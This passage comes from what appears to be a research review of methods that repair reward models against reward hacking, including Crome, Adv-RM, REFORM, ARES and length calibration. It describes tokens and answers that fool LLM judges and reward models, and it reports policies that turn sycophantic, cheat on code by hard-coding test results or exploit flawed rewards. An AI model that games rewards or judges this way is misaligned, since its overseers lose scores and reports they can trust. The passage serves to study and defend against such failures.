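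tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss has its minimum of 0.69 at Δ = 0 and rises to 0.81 when either answer leads by one point. Ties therefore keep the score gap from growing indefinitely, as it can with one-sided pairs alone. In the bread example, suppose the developer adds one tie between the plain and the jargon version of the wrong answer for every one-sided pair. With everything else fixed, the best w is then about −0.7, whereas without the ties the loss keeps falling as w decreases. A small penalty remains because the one-sided pairs still push w down.

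Srivastava and colleagues found that all four versions of Crome with ties did better than the version without them. The version that used unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Ties between the preferred answer and a losing answer rewritten to match its content gave the best results on reWordBench, a benchmark that alters answers without changing their meaning. Ties between an answer and its paraphrase also helped, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label wrong.

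The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. The comparison models were an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers that do not belong to the prompt. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, then Crome's lead or deficit against RRM in each category, in percentage points. A pairwise model compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately.

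| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scalar | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scalar | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
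| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scalar | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Crome had the higher average in every row, mostly because of its higher scores on safety and reasoning. It scored slightly lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six rows and on harder chat comparisons in three. Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer safe or correct, which the extra pairs pass on to the reward model. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model averaged 85.2%, and its lead over RRM was about half as large as with Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as evidence that the method itself works, but the drop suggests that the choice of rewriter matters about as much.

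The reWordBench results are the best evidence that the repair generalised. The benchmark's 23 alterations include paraphrases, stray punctuation and irrelevant code, and Crome had trained on none of them directly. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B version came out ahead on 21 of the 23. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore already had most of its advantage on unaltered answers, and only a small part came from greater resistance to the alterations.

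Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, using GPT-4 to compare the answers that different reward models picked from the same policy. At N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, with the rest tied. At N = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. The ratio stayed at about two to one, so stronger selection did not reduce the advantage. But 32 draws is mild optimisation, and GPT-4's verdicts can differ from the true reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language-model judges preferred flattering answers roughly 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time.

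The paper's theoretical argument is too reassuring. It proves that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so a developer need not know what they are. One condition is that changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious one. Clarity and length violate this condition, because making a response clearer can change its length, and they are the kind of case for which the method needs ties.

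Training on ties also assumes that the property should never matter, but length sometimes should. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Unrelated-question ties reduce this problem because they constrain scores only where neither answer is relevant. But a reward model could then learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

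Real answers don't come with labels showing which features should affect the score, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned those features or spurious ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small network on synthetic data, where the researchers know which inputs are spurious and can measure how much the score changes when only those inputs change.

### Answers with nothing in them

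Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, fixed a cruder fault. Their reward models are language-model judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a policy's answer, and return YES or NO. In one training run, the policy collapsed into replies of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. Zhao and colleagues listed ten such triggers (a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openers in four languages) and measured how often various judges accepted each one as a correct answer.

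For the repair, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled all these sentences NO because they typically describe what the problem requires and contain no result. They also checked that none of the ten triggers appeared in the sentences, so that the triggers could serve as a held-out test. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples. Multi-sub RM, an existing judge, serves as a control because its developers trained the same base model on only the original 160,000.

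Averaged over the ten triggers and five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B accepted an empty answer 12.6% of the time before any of this training. The control accepted 1.1% and the repaired judge 0.1%. For the worst combination of trigger and benchmark, the rate was 31.0% before training, 11.5% for the control and 2.9% after the repair. Ordinary training data thus accounted for most of the reduction, much as it did on one of He and colleagues' benchmarks. On four of the five benchmarks, the control's average was already 0.1% or lower, so the repair had little room to improve it. The evidence for the added negatives comes from the fifth, NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions on which the control averaged 5.2% and the repaired judge 0.7%.

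A judge could achieve such rates by answering NO too often, so Zhao and colleagues also checked the repaired judge's verdicts on ordinary answers. The repair did no visible harm to these. Agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance), was 0.90 for the repaired judge and 0.91 for the control. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that use reference answers, the repaired judge scored 94.5% and the control 95.0%, and on the harder version they scored 84.4% and 82.5%, respectively.

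The correction carried over from whole English sentences to a colon and to the Japanese word for "solution". This is probably because none of these replies contains an answer, and a judge with a reference answer should always reject such a reply. Penalizing them therefore can't hurt good replies, whereas penalizing jargon or lists could, because plenty of good answers contain them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they dealt only with openers and not with phrases that close an argument, such as those that signal self-checking. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, December 2025) reported many more triggers than the original ten. On 2–10% of prompts, depending on the dataset, at least one of these fooled the repaired judge. The control was fooled only slightly more often. The added examples therefore worked well against the listed triggers but gave little protection against these others.

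### What the pairs leave out

Earlier research on text classifiers found the same limit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "two children are eating pizza" implies "two children are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence breaks the inference, and so does changing "two" to "three". A model trained only on edits to the verb may learn to ignore the number. The paper shows that in a linear model, training treats a relevant feature that no edit changes the same way as a spurious one. Partial editing can therefore make the model perform worse than training without edits would.

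Their experiments support this. They trained one model on 700 ordinary examples plus 700 edits that only inserted words, and another on an equal number of ordinary examples. On new insertions, the model trained with edits was 79.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the other model. It did worse than the other model on examples in which the edit replaced single words (67.8% versus 75.2%) and on negations (55.0% versus 69.3%). With the total amount of data held fixed, models trained on more types of edit did better on a separate dataset.

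*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from simulations. With fewer than 100,000 counterexamples, models improved on cases that resembled the counterexamples but did not learn to rely on the stronger feature that would have solved the task in general. These models were much smaller than today's reward models, and Crome's results on reWordBench suggest that newer ones transfer better. But the risk still applies to Crome, because a quality missing from the language model's list gets no edits, and the reward model could end up giving it less weight. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which Joshi co-authored, considers low diversity less of a concern when the aim is to remove one specific bias. That is a fair defence of a narrow patch, but it gives no reason to expect the patch to fix anything else.

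### What rewriting adds

Rewritten pairs can also introduce new patterns. In the recipe of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrites only the losing answer of each new pair, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing as well as the jargon. The paper's test would not reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both answers in every test pair. This also means that a general penalty on GPT-4o's style cannot explain the measured gains. Rewriting both answers in the training pairs would be an easy precaution.

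Human edits can also reinforce shortcuts. Joshi and He found that crowdworkers' edits to inference examples strengthened a model's known tendencies to judge by the words that the sentences share or by the presence of a negation. Editors can easily produce both patterns when their task is to flip a label with as few changes as possible.

When a language model does the editing, the results depend heavily on how well it knows the subject. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) used generated examples to train smaller classifiers. The examples raised accuracy by about 11 points on sentiment analysis, where the language model itself was about 93% accurate. They lowered performance by 4 points on identifying relations between named people and organisations, where the language model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 22%. The generated examples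 also leaned heavily towards some labels. A model with a similarly weak grasp of medicine could not reliably make one fact in a medical answer wrong while leaving the others intact.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) adds that rewriters may pass on biases from their own training data. However, its authors inspected the rewrites and found them satisfactory, and the resulting classifiers generalised better.

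A subtler gap appears when the rewriter uses only the most likely reading of a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that should judge how helpful a product review is, whether or not the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are sincere and one is sarcastic. The rewriter treats a positive review as sincere and writes a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product could also have written the positive review, and would have written a neutral one if they had liked it. Because the rewriter never produces the neutral version, the training data pairs positive reviews only with negative ones, and the classifier may still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving the rewriter several plausible contexts. For a reward model, that could mean asking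 for the jargon of a lawyer, a physician and a salesman instead of jargon in general.

Developers can also filter the rewrites automatically. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses rewrites of preferred answers to detect shortcuts in training pairs, discards a rewrite if it shares too few words with the original or, in some subject areas, if it does not preserve the numbers. It shortens a preferred answer only when that answer is much longer than the rejected one, since length cannot otherwise explain the preference. These checks catch rewrites that lose much of the content, but they would miss one that changes "is safe during pregnancy" to "is not safe during pregnancy", because nearly every word is the same.

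## Retraining on failures found by automated search

The methods in the previous section start from a list of biases, qualities that should count, or empty replies. An automated search can instead look for answers that a particular reward model misjudges, for whatever reason, and the developer adds them to the training data with the right label. Finding the right label is difficult. An optimiser can easily find an answer with a very high score, but the answer may deserve it, and asking people about thousands of candidates would be expensive. Adv-RM takes its labels from a second reward model, REFORM from the policy that writes the answer, and ARES from the nature of the request.

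### A policy trained to fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to write bad answers that score well. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ the score from a second reward model, and T(x) the average r₁ of an ordinary policy's answers to prompt x. After rescaling, each model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial policy earns

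r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x), and
r₁(x, y) − C otherwise,

where the constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21 points, while one that scores 3 and 1 earns −7. Once an answer passes the threshold, the policy therefore gains little by raising r₁ further and a great deal by lowering r₂.

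The second model's low score thus replaces a human judgment that the answer is poor. Bukharin and colleagues tested this substitution in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with a "gold" reward model as the true reward and two smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. The disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversarial policy's answers. Because extreme disagreement usually means a bad answer and mild disagreement is mostly noise, they keep an answer only if r₁ exceeds T(x) and the weighted gap r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

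Each answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is an answer with an above-average r₁ from the ordinary policy. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model, add the failures they find, and train again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, so they stop.

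In the synthetic setting, the full attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts. The standard for success was strict, requiring an above-average r₁ and a gold score near the bottom of the range for ordinary answers. The attack succeeded on 16% of prompts with equal weights on the two models, and on none without the threshold.

The attack also worked on three large public reward models. Annotators who did not know where the answers came from agreed that the higher-scoring adversarial answer was worse in 100% of the pairs for Skywork-Gemma-27B, 83% for Llama-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-340B. When a policy was simply trained against the same models for too long, without the second model, annotators agreed in only 18–24% of pairs. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to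 answers without punctuation. An auditor would be unlikely to test for any of these. The attacks also hardly transferred between models, which is a good argument for searching each model separately. A language-model judge would have missed some of them too. Llama 3 405B agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in only 24% of the Llama-Nemotron pairs.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, rather than on these three. They trained policies against the repaired models. With real preference data, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, the gold score fell much less late in training, but its peak was only slightly higher. A developer who knew when to stop training would therefore gain little, though in practice nobody knows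 exactly when to stop. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It fell 1.1 points on ordinary chat and rose 2.9 points on harder chat comparisons. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. Every pair also ranks ordinary text above unusual text, so an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style would be ranked lower if the second model happened to score it too low.

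### Steering each answer towards a mistake

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present REFORM, which uses the reward model to choose the words of an answer as a policy writes it. This avoids training an attacker with reinforcement learning. REFORM starts from an existing preference pair and looks for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

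REFORM searches for good answers that score too low by using a policy that matches the raters' preferences. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each one, and the search picks a token that gives a low score, subject to a term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score too high, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels flipped, and picks high-scoring tokens instead. Scoring unfinished answers is a shortcut, because the reward model was trained on complete ones. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens exposed more overrated bad answers but made the text less readable.

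The search covers only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model already ranks correctly by the widest margins. Pathmanathan and Huang choose them because their earlier work suggests that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. By the end of training, the original pairs barely affect the weights, but a successful variant has a larger effect because the model ranks it wrongly.

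A variant of the preferred answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a variant of the rejected answer counts as one if it scores above the original preferred answer. Pathmanathan and Huang put each failure into a new pair with the correct ranking, then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

The published dataset sizes leave some doubt about whether this filter was applied. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and PKU BeaverTails grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, which is exactly two variants for every selected pair. A filter should have removed some of these variants, especially as Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search often failed to find overrated bad answers. Either the sizes were counted before filtering, or training also included variants that the reward model judged correctly.

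Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by having Llama 3 70B alter the preferred answers in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful words, and misspelling them. They measured how much less often the reward models ranked the preferred answer higher. The repaired models lost less accuracy on average, though slightly more when harmful words were capitalised. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 reports an average improvement of 35–45% across models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. If the figure refers to the loss of accuracy, a change that made the original model lose 20% of its correct rankings would make the repaired one lose 11–13%.

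The same abstract claims no loss of quality on ordinary data. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% and from 68.75% to 67.01%. These drops, of three pairs and about nine, are small enough to be chance. The result depended on retraining from scratch on all the data. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails model on the failures alone, its accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a loss term to keep the model's internal representation close to the old one raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

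One of their examples shows how the labels can go wrong. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred answer suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. The search turned the preferred answer into a garbled refusal, which counted as a failure because the reward model scored it −3.6, below the rejected answer's 0.7. The new pair teaches the reward model that a garbled refusal is better than a mildly unpleasant prank. That may be right if only harmlessness counts, but it also rewards refusing a fairly innocent question. The tests on trained policies would not have revealed this problem, because their measure of "utility" is a harmfulness rating that gives a complete refusal the best mark.

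The robustness test similarly counts only cases in which an alteration makes a good answer lose. In one printed example, repeating words in the preferred answer lowered the original model's score from 3.3 to −8.4. The repaired model appears to have given the plain version 3.4 and the repetitive version 8.75, although the column heading is unclear. The test would count this as a success, but a policy could now gain more than five points by repeating itself. One example proves little, especially as the rewrite also changed the prompt. But Pathmanathan and Huang also ask whether a reward model that tolerates such flaws would lead a policy to produce them. They answer that an ordinary policy does not write this way and that the KL penalty keeps it from starting, which makes the repair depend on mild optimisation. Under mild optimisation, using best-of-16 sampling or reinforcement learning with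 early stopping, readability did hold up and the answers were rated slightly less harmful.

### Repairing the reward model before the policy

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, look for harmful requests that expose the policy, the reward model, or both. An uncensored language model writes the requests, along with a harmful answer and a safe answer to each. The policy under test also answers, and a judge model rates the harm in its answer from 0 to 5. The results fall into three types:

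- Type A: the reward model gives a high score to the prepared harmful answer, but the policy does not write a harmful answer itself.
- Type B: the policy writes a harmful answer, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- Type C: the policy writes a harmful answer, and the reward model gives it a high score.

ARES first fine-tunes the reward model on the failures that involve a reward model mistake, types A and C. It then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy on the requests behind types B and C, in which the policy made a mistake. Liang and colleagues argue that the order matters because, if the policy were trained first, the faulty reward model would keep rewarding it for the harmful answers in type C.

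Every failure pair ranks a safe answer above a harmful one. If the safe answers are mostly refusals, training on these pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour refusals in general, just as one-sided pairs can teach it to penalise all jargon. The training data for both stages therefore also includes HelpSteer2, a general helpfulness dataset, and FalseReject, which is meant to discourage needless refusals. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of removing each dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful StrongReject requests that the policy answered safely, the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that it refused, and its accuracy on MMLU.

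| Training data | Safe answers, StrongReject | Wrong refusals, XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 79 | 7 | 48 |
| Full mix | 97 | 10 | 56 |
| Without HelpSteer2 | 96 | 14 | 51 |
| Without FalseReject | 99 | 19 | 54 |

FalseReject prevented almost half of the wrong refusals but lowered safety by two points. Even with FalseReject, the policy refused harmless requests somewhat more often than before the repair. The reward model showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its accuracy on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its accuracy on XSTest requests that a model should answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Its results on chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point.

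Training the policy alone, without repairing the reward model, produced most of the gain on StrongReject and about half of the gain on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues trained only the policy, using the original reward model and 3,000 requests from the same search. Safe answers reached 94% on StrongReject and rose from 75% to 86% on HarmBench. The full repair, with 4,000 failures, reached 97% and 95%. It had already reached 91% on HarmBench with only 2,000 failures, so the larger dataset does not explain the difference.

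They also ran the same two-stage repair with 10,800 pairs from a general safety dataset instead of the search results. This gave 94% on StrongReject and 88% on HarmBench, with wrong refusals at 9%. The 4,000 failures from the search therefore improved safety more than the 10,800 general pairs did, and wrong refusals differed by only one point.

### How the labels can fail

Adv-RM's labels depend on the second reward model being right when the two disagree strongly. If both models overrate flattery, a flattering answer might score 2 on each. With λ = 10, the adversarial policy would lose 18 points for writing it, so the search would avoid answers that exploit the bias. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an answer that every reward model overrates. As with any ensemble, this risk is greatest when the models learned from the same raters.

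REFORM assumes that a policy trained on the raters' preferences keeps writing good answers even while the reward model steers its choice of words. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the generated answers still belonged to the right class, but no human checked the variants before training, and they suggest adding this step. A human check would catch garbled or irrelevant variants but miss any bias that the checkers share with the original raters. For example, if the original raters liked flattery, the policy will write flattering answers and REFORM will label them as good.

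ARES has the firmest grounds for its labels because it deals with requests that a model should refuse under a written usage policy. The correct ranking does not depend on the preferences used to train the reward model, so ARES could even correct a bias that began with the raters. To check the judge, Liang and colleagues asked three security researchers to label 100 of the policy's answers. They agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" verdicts. But such labels exist only where somebody has written a rule, and a usage policy doesn't cover whether an essay is too long or a compliment is insincere. ARES also works from a hand-written list of harmful topics, so its developers specify the area to search, though not the reward model's particular mistakes there.

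### Tests that the search did not produce

A repaired reward model should resist the search that supplied its new training data, so its resistance is only weak evidence about other failures. The fall in Adv-RM's own attack rate is weak evidence for this reason, as is the drop in ARES's discovery rate from 63.5% to 4.3% when Liang and colleagues repeated their search. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy, which is a better test because that policy optimizes the score without a second model guiding it.

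In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on behaviour that Adv-RM does not target directly. They measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its answers became, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected test results. They also retrained a reward model on failures found by their own adversarial policy. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

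| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Average of several | Adv-RM | Retrained on Beigi and colleagues' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 49.8 | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 198 | 184 |
| Cheating on code, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

Adv-RM reduced all three problems, so its benefits extend beyond gibberish and missing punctuation. But 40% of the increase in sycophancy and more than 60% of the increase in cheating remained. On sycophancy, it did only two points better than averaging several reward models, which involves no search. Beigi and colleagues blame biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data, which fits the weakness in its labels. Training on the failures their own method found worked better on these three measures, though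 the resulting policy was slightly less helpful than Adv-RM's. These results call for some caution because Beigi and colleagues ran Adv-RM as a competitor to their method.

REFORM's four alterations came from a separate language model, which makes the test more independent than a repeat of the search. But the search's own output included misspellings, odd capitals and padding, so the repaired model had probably seen flaws like three of the four alterations in training. It is unclear whether the improvement would extend to flattery or false confidence. ARES has the best independent evidence, because other researchers wrote StrongReject, HarmBench and the RewardBench data. But all of that evidence concerns safety, and Liang and colleagues say their method is not designed to resist strings of text optimised to break a model.

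*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training reward models and search-ranking models against one attack protects them against others. The attacks included random typing errors, word swaps guided by the model's gradients, plausible word replacements, and the insertion of unrelated sentences. The tests needed no new human labels, because an attack counted as successful if an edited version of a rejected answer outscored the preferred one, or if inserting an unrelated sentence raised a preferred answer's score. Training against a single kind of attack often failed to protect against the rest. Combining several kinds protected better, sometimes even better than training only on the kind of attack used in the test. Reward models with the combined training also reduced reward hacking in RLHF.

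Tamber and colleagues allowed most attacks up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round, because smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were. They note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test Adv-RM against standard attacks of this sort. Adv-RM stopped finding new weaknesses after two rounds, but it may have exhausted only the weaknesses that its own search could find.

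## Correcting the score without retraining the model

Retraining a reward model to fix one bias changes weights that affect every score. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned a reward model on failures alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to barely better than guessing. A developer can avoid this risk by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the score instead. The policy then trains on the model's score plus a correction, which the developer can inspect, weaken or remove later. Some corrections depend on a single measurable property, such as length, and apply to every answer. Others apply only in a region where someone has found the score to be wrong.

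### Subtracting the trend with length

The crudest correction that applies everywhere is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character. Its effect depends on how widely the model's scores vary. At 0.001 points per character, a setting from earlier work, 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. That hardly matters if a model's scores for one prompt span thirty points, but it would outweigh any difference between them if they span half a point.

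Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate how much each reward model pays for length and subtract that amount. They split the score into two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

Here x is a prompt with its answer, c(x) is the answer's length in characters, b is a bias that depends only on length, and r* is the calibrated score that remains without the bias. Nobody can observe b directly, so they use r̂(c), the score one would predict for an answer from its length alone. The corrected gap between two answers is

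corrected gap = [r(x₁) − r(x₂)] − [r̂(c(x₁)) − r̂(c(x₂))]

Suppose answers of 1,500 characters score 2.2 on average and answers of 500 characters score 1.0. If a long answer scores 2.5 and a short one scores 1.6, the long answer is ahead by 0.9 points. Subtracting the 1.2 points expected from the difference in length leaves a gap of −0.3, so the short answer ranks higher. Two answers of equal length keep their original gap.

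The simplest estimate of r̂ is the average score of all answers within a certain distance in length. If that distance is too wide, the average blurs real changes in the bias, and if it is too narrow, the average depends on a handful of answers. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression. For each answer, they take a fixed share of the dataset closest to it in length and fit a straight line through the scores, giving the closest answers the most weight. They then repeat the fit with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't distort the curve. The procedure needs no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

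They tested the method on 33 public reward models, using RewardBench. Regression alone raised the average result by 2.93 points, and applying a length penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. Five of the 33 models got worse with regression alone, by about one point at most. The average absolute rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. The correction also reversed few rankings in models that initially had little length preference.

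Regression's advantage over plain averaging was clearest on a less common kind of reward model, whose score comes from comparing a language model's probabilities before and after preference training. Across 46 of these models, regression improved results by about 1.6 points on average. Plain averaging also helped most of them, but it lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's result from 71.5 to 49.9.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies on corrected scores. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they scored five answers from a language model and used the best and worst as a pair for direct preference optimisation. They evaluated the trained policies with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The benchmark statistically adjusts the results to remove the influence of answer length on GPT-4's judgments.

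| Policy and reward model | Win rate, original score | Win rate, corrected score | Characters, original score | Characters, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The answers became 15–24% shorter and won 7 to 10 percentage points more often. A plain length penalty achieved much of this, reaching a 48.4% win rate with Llama and GRM, for example. The evaluation and the method both assume that any advantage associated with length is undeserved, so a policy that had lost some useful detail would not necessarily score worse. Eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, provide some evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. Preference training lowered the average result on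 these, and correcting the reward scores made the drop smaller.

### When longer answers are better

The average score at a given length contains more than the bias. It also contains the average true quality of answers of that length. If r* is the true reward, the regression estimates

r̂(c) ≈ b(c) + average of r* at length c

so what remains after subtraction is each answer's quality relative to other answers of the same length. Huang and colleagues assume that the second term is the same at every length. When that is true, subtracting r̂ removes the bias and nothing else.

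In the earlier example, length predicted a lead of 1.2 points. Suppose 0.4 of that is bias and 0.8 reflects longer answers in this dataset being more complete. The long answer should then win by 0.5 points, but subtracting the full 1.2 points makes the short one win. More scored answers would not reveal the mistake, because the regression uses only lengths and scores. The split has to come from another source, such as counterfactual pairs that differ only in padding.

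Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They multiply the subtracted term by a constant γ, so that a developer can remove half the trend or more than all of it. The best value on RewardBench was 1.4, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time there, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat comparisons. Some of the 2.93-point gain may therefore come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers, and the same correction could lower accuracy on data where thorough answers are preferred.

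Fein and colleagues' audit is a stricter test of the assumption. The four newer reward models they audited gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2 but penalised padding in mathematics solutions. A regression fitted on RewardBench 2 would show scores rising with length, and subtracting that trend would make the penalty on padded mathematics even larger.

Another problem is that the regression pools answers to all prompts, although only score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter. If answers to story requests are longer and score two points higher than answers to definition requests, the regression finds a length trend even if length makes no difference within either group. The correction would then wrongly penalise the longer of two stories. Fitting the regression to gaps between answers to the same prompt would avoid this. Huang and colleagues do this for GPT-4 as a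 judge, because its verdicts are already comparisons.

The method extends to any property that a program can count. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the RewardBench average by 1.86 points. Correcting for formatting and length together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two properties overlap, and that their distance measure treats both as equally important when they may not be. Adding more properties to the regression therefore does not reliably remove more bias.

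### Learning a correction where the reward is too high

A regional correction starts from particular mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, present Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It repairs reward functions that a person has written by hand as a formula, so its results are not direct evidence about reward models trained on preferences. The policies control simulated systems and do not write text. The faults are easy to recognise, however:

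- A traffic reward for high average speed leads automated cars to block an on-ramp, so that vehicles already on the motorway can drive freely.
- A pandemic reward that omits the political cost of lockdowns leads to strict rules even when infections are low.
- An insulin reward that puts cost first leads to cheap treatment and poor health.
- A gardening reward that counts tomatoes that look watered leads a robot to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look wet.

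PBRR keeps the original formula and adds a learned correction g:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_original(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that takes the current state s, the action a and the next state s′ as inputs. Before the first repair, it is zero everywhere. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then records trajectories of what that policy and a second policy do in the same environment. A judge compares pairs of trajectories, one from each policy, and PBRR refits g to all the judgements so far.

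The second policy, called the reference policy, only provides a contrast. Unlike in RLHF, nothing keeps the trained policy close to it. If the trained policy blocks the on-ramp and the reference policy drives more or less normally, the judge's preference singles out the blocking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how an earlier method failed without this contrast. It compared trajectories mostly from the trained policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. The judge preferred those that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward for those tomatoes. The policy then kept returning to them and never explored the rest of the garden.

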